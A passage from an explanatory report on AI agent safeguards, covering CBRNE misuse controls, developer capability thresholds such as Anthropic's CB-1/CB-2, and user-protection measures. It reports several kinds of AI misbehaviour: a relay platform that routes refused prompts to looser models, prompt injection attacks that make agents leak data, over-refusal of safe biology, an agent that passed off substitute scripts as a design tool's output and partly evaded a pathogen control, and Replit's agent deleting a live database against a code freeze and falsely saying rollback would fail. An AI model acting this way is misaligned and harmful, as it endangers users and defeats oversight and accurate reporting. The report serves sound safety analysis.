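
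*Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes another case that shows the limits of bans. A classifier blocked a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. The request had come through an intermediary platform that automatically sent rejected prompts to other companies' models with looser safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts and helped take down the relay networks. The operator had to spend some time and effort getting around the ban, but returned with new identities and continued the activity.

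Account-level detection also requires data, and some customers don't want a developer to keep any. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. It is developing an alternative in which automated monitoring runs on prompts and answers stored in the customer's own systems.

### Legitimate biologists and verified access

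Over-blocking affects a small group of users. Anthropic compared Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are also the same underlying model, on a test of scientific research by agents. Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to Fable's safeguards. The average loss is only 0.7 percentage points, but a virologist may find that the safeguards block most of their work. After the August update, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

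ChatGPT agent had the same problem on a smaller scale. Experts trying to get around its safeguards reported 25 cases in which it was too cautious about safe biology. These mistakes also reduce safety, because they affect some people who work on vaccines and other defences against biological threats.

Verified access is meant to solve this by relaxing the safeguards for users who have been checked. OpenAI planned such a programme for ChatGPT agent, in which approved customers would get detailed answers to dual-use questions while the system continued to block weaponisation. OpenAI now has two routes. Organisations that want to use its main models apply through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which requires information about the applicant and the intended use. The second route gives access to a specialised model, which OpenAI introduced in April 2026 and opened to eligible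 organisations worldwide in September, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

According to The Decoder, an organisation seeking access to GPT-Rosalind must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have adequate controls against abuse, and limit access to approved users in a secure environment. OpenAI also sponsors access for vetted outside developers who build tools for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*).

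Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. R&D World described the program as open only by invitation to selected US organisations, but life scientists can now apply, according to Anthropic's page for Mythos 5.2.

Verified access reduces frustration and also makes alarms more useful. If most biologists move to a vetted service, a larger share of the remaining alarms on the public one are likely to deserve attention. But the conditions for access favour large institutions. An independent researcher or a small laboratory in a poor country may have good reasons to use the model but lack a compliance department to document them.

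The main weakness of background checks is that they can confirm identity but not intent. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the people in Anthropic's five cases were working scientists, and that the company could not assert they meant any harm. The chikungunya application described its researchers as civilians, although the work was linked to a military research institute. The expert behind the 2001 anthrax attack might also have passed such a check. So developers still need to monitor verified users, though with rules that suit professional research.

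### Limits on tools

Developers and agent builders can also restrict what the agent does with its tools. OpenAI let ChatGPT agent's terminal make only simple download requests, for images and certain datasets, and blocked the agent from some websites associated with harmful or illegal activity. OpenAI introduced the terminal limits to protect users from prompt injection, but such limits can also make some kinds of misuse harder.

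An outside test shows why relying on such side effects is risky. SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks from AI, tested whether a version of ChatGPT agent without refusal training could use a biological design tool. The agent failed to install or run the tool, wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's results. This would have misled a malicious user, but OpenAI does not attribute the failure to any safeguard, and a more capable agent might succeed.

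A more dependable approach is for the supplier of a hazardous tool to check its own users, as a commercial laboratory can, because the check applies whichever agent calls the tool. The check doesn't help when the text of an answer is itself dangerous, or when the user can download the tool and run it elsewhere.

### Screening DNA orders

Some safeguards are entirely outside the AI system. Many biological projects need custom DNA, which most laboratories buy from specialised companies. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks whether the customer is a real institution with a plausible need. If either check raises a concern, staff can ask for more information or refuse the order.

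Screening works the same whether or not the customer used AI, and it acts when the person needs physical material and advice is no longer enough. But not every supplier screens, and each sees only its own orders. Comparing orders with known sequences also works less well for a new design that resembles nothing on the list, so checking the customer becomes more important as AI design tools improve.

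AI can also weaken these outside checks. SecureBio gave ChatGPT agent a simulated task that involved obtaining a pathogen by evading an established control, and the agent partly succeeded. So it makes sense that OpenAI puts help with evading DNA screening in its most restricted class, which the model should refuse for everyone. Refusals make screening harder to evade, and screening can still stop someone who gets past the refusals.

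### When anyone can download the model

Most of these layers work only if the developer runs the model on its own computers. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy. The developer can't monitor conversations with that copy, ban or verify its users, or withdraw it. The developer can publish a classifier alongside the weights, but a malicious user can run the model without it. A company that hosts the model for others can restore some of these layers, but only for its own customers.

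Refusal training changes a model's weights, so its effects remain when users download the model. But users can remove them by training their copies further, and can try jailbreaks as often as they like without risking a ban.

Filtering the training data is more durable because it leaves no safeguard in the model to switch off. To restore the knowledge, someone has to collect the missing material and train the model on it. Experts could do this, but they need the model's help less than novices, who may not know what is missing. The filter is therefore likely to be most useful against novices.

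Filtering is a weaker safeguard if the downloaded model runs inside an agent with web search. The filtered model could probably repeat instructions it found online, but it might be worse at explaining why an experiment had failed, because that requires an understanding of the field. Troubleshooting is one of the most important ways models could help a novice. This suggests that developers should pay particular attention to practical troubleshooting knowledge when they filter, and not only to instructions that anyone can find online.

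The drawback of filtering training data is that it affects all users equally. Anthropic can give a verified virologist fewer restrictions on the same model, but verification can't restore knowledge the model never learned. A developer could publish a filtered model and offer an unfiltered one to vetted users, but it would have to train more than one version.

Downloadable models also limit what safeguards on other models can achieve. The platform in the chikungunya case sent rejected prompts to more permissive models, and a downloaded model could serve the same purpose. Strict safeguards on the best model therefore prevent only the harm that people could do with it but not with the best unguarded alternative. Checks outside the AI system don't have this limitation.

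| Part of the agent | Safeguard | Who operates it | Main blind spot | Does it work on downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model: knowledge | Filtering of training data | Model developer | Material that search or the user adds to the prompt | Yes, unless someone retrains the model |
| Model: behaviour | Refusal training | Model developer | False claims about purpose; jailbreaks | Partly; users can remove it |
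| Prompt and answer | Classifiers | Model developer or host | Projects divided into harmless-looking requests | Only if the user keeps them |
| Conversation and tool calls | Monitors | Model developer or agent builder | Other sessions and other companies' models | Only if the user keeps them |
| User account | Detection and bans | Model developer or host | New identities; patient users | No |
| Access to the model | Verification of scientists | Model developer | Qualified people with bad intent | No |
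| Tools | Limits on calls; checks on users | Agent builder or tool supplier | Dangerous text; tools that run elsewhere | Only the supplier's own checks |
| Outside the agent | Screening of DNA orders and customers | DNA supplier | New designs; suppliers that don't screen | Yes |

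## When must safeguards be strengthened, and how is it shown that they are enough?

Strong safeguards are expensive and block some legitimate research, so developers don't apply them to every model. The largest developers have published policies with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic calls this an "if-then" approach. For example, if a model could help someone make a dangerous weapon, the developer must add stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights.

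A developer therefore has to decide whether a model has reached a threshold and, if it has, whether the safeguards are good enough. Both decisions have become difficult for the strongest models of 2026.

### What the thresholds are

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for novel ones (CB-2).

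| | CB-1: known weapons | CB-2: novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| What the model makes possible | Significant help to make or obtain a catastrophic weapon and use it | Developing and using a new weapon without one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise need |
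| Anthropic's own plan | Keep or improve its "ASL-3" protections | Apply equally strong protections to more uses; advise policymakers on the most worrying threats |
| Anthropic's recommendation for all developers | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | The same argument for well-resourced groups, which probably requires much stronger security |

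Anthropic's ASL-3 protections include classifiers, vetting of users who want exemptions, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and measures against theft of model weights. For CB-2, the weapon must be able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

The CB-2 definition also compares the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline matters because models improve in small steps. If Anthropic compared each model only with the previous one, none might seem to add much, even if the whole series had made a great difference.

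The last two rows of the table differ because Anthropic now separates what it promises from what it thinks safety requires. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

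Anthropic expects to keep meeting its industry-wide recommendation for known weapons, but doesn't guarantee it. It states no such expectation for novel weapons. The policy still commits Anthropic to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors, but only for models that pass a separate threshold for automating AI research, so a model could pass CB-2 without triggering these commitments.

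The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has two levels for biology and chemistry. A model is "High" if it gives people with basic training meaningful help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered, to create known threats. It is "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the work itself through connected equipment without human intervention. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a comparable model without similar safeguards.

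Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". In the 2025 versions, the CBRN level covers all four fields, and a model reaches it if it gives people with limited resources substantial help towards mass-casualty attacks. Before the company can release such a model generally, an internal governance body must approve a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk is acceptable.

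OpenAI's Critical level is the most explicit of these about agents, since it covers what a model can do through equipment. Anthropic's CB-2 definition refers only to what a team could accomplish "using the model", so Anthropic has to decide which tools to include in its tests.

### The evidence on Mythos 5

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, shows how hard it can be to apply a threshold. The company treated the underlying model as past CB-1 but not CB-2. It also concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give significant uplift to well-resourced threat actors.

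For most of the tests on people and on known weapons, Anthropic used an earlier version of the model with its training to refuse removed. This prevents refusals from hiding what the model can do. The automated tests gave these results:

| Test | Relevant to | Point of comparison | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | Known weapons | Expert average: 22% | 56% |
| Two long virology tasks | Known weapons | Score Anthropic considers notable: 0.80 | 0.77 and 0.91 |
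| Designing DNA orders that evade screening | Known weapons | "Low concern" level: all 10 pathogens | 2 of 10 |
| Predicting the properties of RNA sequences | Novel weapons | 57 skilled people | Above the 90th percentile |
| Designing RNA sequences | Novel weapons | The same 57 people | Above the 75th percentile |

The CB-1 decision was fairly easy. Anthropic doesn't claim to have proved that Mythos 5 crosses this threshold, but it would need compelling evidence to conclude that the model doesn't. It followed the same rule in 2025, when it deployed Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

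The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from an exercise on protecting rice against a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists each worked with an expert in using language models. Three were specialists in plant disease, two of them world-leading, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Outside graders estimated that each team's 16 hours of work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

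Anthropic takes this as a sign that Mythos 5 cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The result is consistent with that, but six teams are too few to establish it. If all six were equally good, the three generalist teams would take the top two places by chance one time in five (3/6 × 2/5). Every team also had access to the model, so we can't tell from this exercise how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

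Other evidence supported the same conclusion. Several experts reported that the model did work they would normally have hired a specialist consultant to do. It was also the most accurate of all the models at predicting whether modified versions of a harmless virus would assemble properly, and it kept its accuracy when given misleading training data that made other models less accurate.

However, Anthropic found two main weaknesses in Mythos 5. The model combined and extended published knowledge well but rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. It also had poor strategic judgement. It sometimes identified a flaw in a plan but carried out the plan anyway, and its first estimates were often too optimistic. In a separate trial, five three-person teams used the model to develop catastrophic scenarios, and reviewers who examined the plans closely found critical gaps in every one.

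Anthropic couldn't test in a laboratory whether Mythos 5's designs would work. It also gave less weight to high test scores because AI systems often do worse in real work than on well-defined tasks, and because getting the best science out of a model still takes considerable expertise. It concluded that Mythos 5 was near but below the CB-2 threshold, and that the model might already replace world-class experts in a few areas.

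### Was it reasonable to leave Mythos 5 below CB-2?

Whether a model crosses CB-2 depends on whether it can replace a specialist, not on how much risk it adds. Suppose one model raises an expert team's chance of success from 2% to 6% but can't replace anyone on the team. Another raises the chance from zero to 1% for a team that lacks a necessary specialist. The first model adds more risk per attempt, but only the second clearly fits the definition.

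Mythos 5 looks more like the first model. Anthropic believes Mythos 5 can probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially raise their chances of success.

The wording of the threshold was also new, as Anthropic had revised it on 26 May, two weeks before it published the card. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the earlier version was about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and that Anthropic presented the change as a clarification. But the company's change log lists it as a revision of the threshold, separately from minor changes in terminology.

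Mythos 5 would have been harder to place below a threshold about assistance. This doesn't show that Anthropic changed the wording to get a particular result. Replacing a scarce expert may well be the more important danger, and the two versions may also differ in how severe the harm must be. But a threshold is less convincing when the developer rewrites it shortly before applying it to a borderline model.

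The burden of proof also differs between the two thresholds. Anthropic treats a model as past CB-1 unless there is compelling evidence that it isn't, but it treated Mythos 5, a borderline case, as below CB-2. Under the CB-1 rule, Mythos 5 would probably have counted as past CB-2.

The decision made less difference to Fable 5's users than one might expect, because Anthropic's main promise for a CB-2 model is to extend its protections to more uses, and it had already done much of this with Fable 5's biology classifiers.

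The decision mattered more for what Anthropic had to argue. Under the policy, it must publish regular Risk Reports on all its models and discuss whether it meets the recommended standard for any threshold they have crossed. For CB-2, this means arguing that even well-resourced groups won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic acknowledges in the card that a determined and sophisticated state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model without its safeguards, for instance by stealing its weights. It doesn't believe such states are currently prioritising this, but it would have had difficulty making the recommended argument.

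In July, Anthropic also treated a later model, Claude Opus 5, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In September, it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and gave Fable 5.1 the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

### What outsiders could check

Anyone can compare the published definition with the published evidence, as above, and test whether Fable 5 blocks requests about advanced biology. But the most important evidence for the CB-2 decision was expert judgement, and outsiders can't see the experts' transcripts, the plans they produced or the individual grades. Keeping some of this secret is reasonable, because a detailed account of a nearly successful weapons plan would be dangerous.

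Independent reviewers could examine such material in private. Outside organisations supplied much of the evidence for Mythos 5. The consultancy Deloitte ran a team of expert testers, the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics helped design the RNA and virus tests, and outside specialists graded the exercises. But Anthropic judged what the evidence showed. For automated AI research, by contrast, METR tested the model and reached a conclusion consistent with the company's own, according to the card.

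Anthropic's policy doesn't require an outside review of a CB-2 decision. It requires one only if a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusion. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. It would be sensible to require review of CB-2 decisions too, particularly when a model is close to the threshold.

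### The EU's Code of Practice

The developers' policies are voluntary, and each company can rewrite its own. The EU's AI Act is binding. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code lists CBRN attacks and accidents among four "systemic risks" that its signatories must always assess. This risk includes cases where a model makes an attack significantly easier or more damaging.

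The Code distinguishes three sources of risk in a model:

- Capabilities: what the model is able to do, such as troubleshoot an experiment.
- Propensities: what it tends to do, such as refuse a dangerous request or comply.
- Affordances: what its surroundings allow it to do, including its tools, its access to other systems and the amount of human oversight.

"Capability" here means something close to dangerous capability, while much of what the ARC Framework calls a capability would be an affordance. The distinction is useful for agents because connecting a model to biological design software adds an affordance without changing the model's weights. A developer that tested only the model would miss the added affordance.

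Signatories to the Code must define levels of risk, test the model against them and decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a margin for error. They must also apply safeguards and report their reasoning to the EU's AI Office. The Code leaves much of the detail to developers, including exactly where to set the levels.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the AI Act itself gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse of agents, whereas the Code requires extensive measures to prevent it. More broadly, they argue that the Act's design suits agents poorly because it assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable and that each company's role is clear. An agent can gain new tools after release, and the company that adds them may know little about the model's dangerous capabilities.

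The division of duties can leave a gap, because most of the Act's obligations for AI systems apply only to "high-risk" ones, such as those used in education or the administration of justice. Most agents count as AI systems, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that many may not qualify as high-risk. A company that built a biology research agent on another developer's model might therefore have few duties under the Act, even if it added the agent's most dangerous tool. The EU has also delayed the high-risk rules until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

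The Code gives the model's developer a reason to consider such tools in advance, but the developer can't anticipate every combination. It would help if agent builders had to tell the developer when they connected a model to specialised scientific tools.

### From attacker effort to estimated harm

Once a model has crossed a threshold, the developer has to show that its safeguards are sufficient. Early versions of Anthropic's policy listed the required controls. Anthropic now considers such lists too rigid and asks instead for a strong argument that the safeguards are sufficient, though it acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument.

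Joshua Clymer and colleagues published a worked example in 2025, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, about a hypothetical developer. The argument starts with how hard the safeguards are to evade and ends with an estimate of harm:

1. Testers try to get the assistant to answer harmful requests, and the developer measures how much effort this takes.
2. The developer builds an "uplift model", which estimates how much that effort would discourage or slow down malicious users.
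3. It uses the result to estimate the remaining risk and compares this with the level it considers acceptable.
4. After release, it keeps measuring the effort and responds quickly if the safeguards become easier to evade.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 20 people a year seriously attempt a biological attack, and a successful attack would kill 10,000 people on average. Each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI and a 5 in 10,000 chance with an unguarded model.

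- Without AI: 20 × 0.0001 × 10,000 = 20 expected deaths a year.
- With an unguarded model: 20 × 0.0005 × 10,000 = 100 expected deaths a year.
- Added by the model: 80.

Now suppose the tests show that getting useful answers would take weeks of frustrating work, and the developer estimates that 90% of malicious users would give up and gain nothing from the model. If the other 10% got its full benefit, the model would add 8 expected deaths a year. If the developer's limit is 5, the safeguards aren't sufficient, because they would have to deter about 94% of malicious users.

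The example also shows why the fourth step matters. If someone published an easy jailbreak, malicious users would no longer need weeks of work, and the added harm could return to 80 a year. If such a jailbreak worked for one month in every twelve, the average would be about 14 a year, assuming the benefit of using the model is spread evenly over the year. So a developer that fixes jailbreaks quickly can have a lower overall risk than one whose safeguards are slightly harder to break but slow to repair.

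Several of the most important numbers in this method are very uncertain. Nobody knows how many people would make an attempt each year. If 100 did instead of 20, the guarded model would add 40 expected deaths instead of 8, even with the same safeguards. How much a model helps is also uncertain, as the laboratory trial with 153 novices showed. Paid testers may also give up sooner than a determined attacker, or be far more skilled than a typical one.

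A safety case is still better than a general assurance, because critics can see which assumption they disagree with and what would follow from changing it. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic concludes that the catastrophic risk from novel weapons is "low, but higher than for any previous model". This conclusion includes no number or upper limit, so readers can't tell how much worse the evidence would have to be before the company decided differently. Anthropic planned to discuss the remaining risk in more detail in a later Risk Report.

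### Why the failure rates of layers can't simply be multiplied

A safety case also has to explain how the safeguards work together. Suppose a developer has three layers of safeguards and each misses 10% of dangerous requests. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 0.1% of dangerous requests (10% × 10% × 10%). But if they all miss the same requests, the second and third layers add nothing, and 10% get through.

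Even a small overlap in what the layers miss greatly increases the share of requests that get past all three. In the table, each layer still misses 10% of requests overall, but some requests use a trick that works on every layer. On the rest, the layers make mistakes independently.

| Requests with a trick that beats every layer | Requests that get past all three layers |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
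| 1% | About 1.1% |
| 5% | About 5% |
| 10% | 10% |

A trick that works on 1% of requests raises the combined failure rate more than tenfold. Once attackers learn of it, they will use it more often, so the rate could rise even if the safeguards stay the same. For this reason, the earlier estimate of 2.4% for ChatGPT agent may be much too low.

Safeguard layers are likely to share blind spots if they use the same definition of dangerous content, the same training examples or closely related models. In 2024, Anthropic planned four layers for its ASL-3 safeguards: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring afterwards, and detection of new jailbreaks with a rapid response. One possible design for the monitoring used a small Claude model to scan conversations and a larger one to examine anything suspicious. Because both models come from the same family, they might well miss the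 same disguised request.

Developers can also make layers complement each other. Anthropic planned to update its real-time classifiers with examples found by later monitoring. If a developer trains one layer on what another misses, the two layers' mistakes could overlap less than they would by chance, and the combined failure rate could be below 0.1%.

The best way to measure how well layered safeguards work together is to run each attack against the whole system and count how many get through, instead of testing each layer separately and multiplying the failure rates. Using layers that check different things also helps. For example, a cleverly worded prompt is unlikely to fool a DNA supplier that checks whether a customer is a real institution.

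### Between the developer's threshold and the deployer's score

A developer's capability threshold is based on what the model could help someone do, so a model past the threshold needs safeguards even if hardly anyone would misuse it. A deployer's risk score is usually based on how likely harm is in the deployer's own setting and how bad it would be. The ARC Framework's relevance filter can therefore discard a catastrophic risk because it is unlikely.

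These approaches can work well together if the developer handles rare catastrophes and the deployer handles everyday failures. But some risks can fall between them:

| Situation | Why the developer may miss it | Why the deployer may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A model below the threshold gets a specialised biology tool | It tested the model without that tool | Misuse by its own users seems unlikely |
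| A company runs a downloaded model that someone has retrained | It can't see or update the copy | It assumes the original safeguards still work |
| An agent helps with a radiological attack | Its thresholds may cover only chemistry and biology | It has no expertise in the subject |
| An agent helps with an explosive attack that could kill ten people | The harm is too small to count as catastrophic | The victims are outsiders and the likelihood seems low |

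The last two rows show that the term "CBRNE" suggests broader protection than the thresholds provide. Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and OpenAI's 2025 framework left nuclear and radiological risks for further research. These gaps are partly reasonable, because obtaining the materials is the main barrier to nuclear and radiological attacks. Leaving out explosives is harder to justify, because smaller attacks are much more common. Developers' ordinary usage rules can still prohibit help with these weapons, but the special protections for models past a threshold don't necessarily apply.

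For the specialised biology tool, the deployer is best placed to notice the gap, because it knows what it has connected to the model. It can ask the developer which thresholds the model has reached and which tools the tests included. If the tests left out the tool the deployer plans to add, a low likelihood score doesn't justify skipping further testing or giving every user access.

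## Which controls protect users from their own agents?

Unlike safeguards against CBRNE misuse, controls that protect users can rely on their cooperation. But an honest user can still lose money, data or health through almost any part of an agent. The harms fall into four groups by source:

| Source of harm | Where it comes from in the agent | Example | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice that the user acts on | Model; web search; conversation | An invented drug interaction | Links to sources; limits on specialist advice |
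| Destructive or costly actions | Tools and permissions for code, files and payments | A deleted database | Minimum permissions; isolated execution; recoverable deletion; confirmation |
| Hijacking by content the agent reads | Web search, email or memory, plus any tool that can send or spend | A web page that tells the agent to leak private files | Separation of instructions from content; filters; supervised modes |
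| Psychological harm | Model and memory, over a long conversation | Replies that deepen a user's despair | Training; crisis handling |

Permissions and confirmations help most with destructive actions and hijacking, where software can stop the agent before it acts. They do little about bad advice or harmful conversations, because the text itself does the damage.

### The Replit deletion, layer by layer

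In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to proceed without his approval. The agent then wrongly told him that a rollback wouldn't work, and he recovered the data manually.

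When Lemkin asked what had happened, the model's answer referred to panicking over empty query results. This is poor evidence about the cause, since a model's account of its own reasoning may not be accurate. The layers of control are a better guide to what went wrong:

| Layer | Control | Would it have prevented the deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The code freeze and the order to ask first | No, both were in place |
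| Approval | Software that holds destructive commands until a person confirms | Only if Lemkin had understood the command |
| Permissions | Credentials that can't change the live database | Yes |
| Environment | A separate database for development | Yes, if the agent could reach only that one |
| Recovery | Backups that the user can restore without the agent | No, but the loss would have been brief |

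The permission and environment controls are the strongest because they are structural and don't rely on the user being alert. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded to the deletion of a live database with the same kind of fix. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes a beta feature that gives each app a separate development database by default.

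According to NDTV, Masad said that Replit had backups users could restore with one click. However, Lemkin's agent gave him false information about this option. Users need to learn about recovery options from the product itself.

Replit's *Production Databases* now states that the agent can't modify the live database. The agent can still cause data loss indirectly, because Replit copies structural changes from the development database to the live one when the user publishes. If the agent deletes the wrong column in development and the user publishes without noticing, the column is deleted from the live database too. Users can test changes on a preview copy before publishing, and Replit can restore the live database to an earlier point in time. Replit also uses recoverable deletion, so a user who removes a whole live database has seven days to ask for it back.

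### Permissions and sandboxes

Permissions can be much narrower than "no changes to the live database". IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company. Before each monthly cycle, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the records the agent can use and sets limits on expense claims and the total bank transfer. Salaries and account numbers stay in a secure processing area, and the agent receives only reference codes. Hardware blocks any action outside the credential. An error within the limits could still cost money, but a hijacked agent couldn't leak the account numbers because it never receives them.

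Running commands in an isolated sandbox contains the damage from a bad one, but the sandbox takes upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that each new ability needs its own configuration, and that any task requiring network access breaks the isolation.

Neither control stops an agent from doing too much with the access it has. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within the permitted workspace but did more than the user intended.

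### Keeping web pages from giving orders

Prompt injection is hard to prevent because web agents can't reliably tell the user's instructions from the text of a page, as *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) explains. Developers train models to make this distinction anyway. OpenAI measured how often its models resisted attacks without the product's other protections:

| Attack | ChatGPT agent | Operator (o3 version) |
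|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions, text browser | 99.5% | No figure |
| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 95% | 89% |
| Leaking data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% |
| Fetching private data and then leaking it | 67% | 75% |

ChatGPT agent was better than its predecessor at ignoring stray instructions but worse at protecting data. A third of the attempts to make it fetch and leak data succeeded. It also had more tools, so a successful attack could do more harm. OpenAI therefore added automated filters. It also switched off ChatGPT's memory at launch so that attackers couldn't extract what was stored there.

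Newer products still have this problem. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely fails against attacks made directly in the chat, but fails more often against those that come through tools and outside content. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that the agent in its Atlas browser is a more valuable target because it acts inside the user's own browser. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train automated attackers that look for weaknesses before criminals find them.

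Another defence tracks where data came from, so it doesn't rely on the model to recognise an attack. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into the report. The tool and the recipient are permitted, so a check on the final step finds nothing wrong.

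One monitor records which inputs went into every file an agent writes. When the agent tries to send a file, the monitor compares the file's origins with the user's restrictions and can block the transfer. In tests, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When allowed to block actions, it reduced the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%.

### ChatGPT agent's confirmations and watch mode

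OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask the user before finalising actions with outside effects, such as purchases or emails. In OpenAI's tests it asked 91.0% of the time, about as often as the two versions of Operator (90.8% and 92.1%). OpenAI considers 91.0% an underestimate because many apparent failures were errors in the test. The agent did better on critical actions, asking before 100% of financial transactions and changes to document permissions, and 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

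The model was trained to ask for these confirmations, but no separate software forced it to. OpenAI reported the figures as evidence about the agent's mistakes, so they don't indicate how often a hijacked agent would ask for confirmation.

OpenAI added "Watch Mode" on sensitive sites, such as email and banking. Once active, it stayed on for the rest of the task and paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation. This checks that someone is present, but not that they are paying attention. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* adds that users could pause the agent or take over at any time, though the agent sometimes went ahead if the user didn't answer its request for feedback.

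### Do people check what they approve?

Even an agent that always asks protects the user only if the user notices the problem. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. Four groups saw different prompts:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
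| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Better prompts appear to help a great deal, but they roughly double the time per decision, and people found them more demanding. It is uncertain whether the last prompt works better than the full log. The adjusted estimate is 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with an interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. About half the requests in the study were unsafe. Real users rarely see such a high share, so they are probably less alert than these volunteers.

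Evidence from coding agents is more worrying. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are presumably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor replace one prompt in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

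Anthropic sells the alternative to manual approval, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. But the decline over a session is what we would expect from approval fatigue, and independent evidence supports the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't make the effect clear. For instance, a request to run an ordinary setup script doesn't show what the script will delete.

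Users who approve an agent's actions automatically may still be watching it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often than others, but also interrupted the agent more often. They may be moving from checking each step to supervising the whole task.

### Would fewer approvals work better?

The usual answer to approval fatigue is to ask for approval only at irreversible or high-stakes steps. IMDA adds that requests should be short and make the risk clear. Some of Anthropic's data supports asking less often. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that people think harder about a few substantial decisions. But plans may also need more correction than commands.

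*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough to protect users. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group was asked to approve each action. A second relied on a model to review the actions. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

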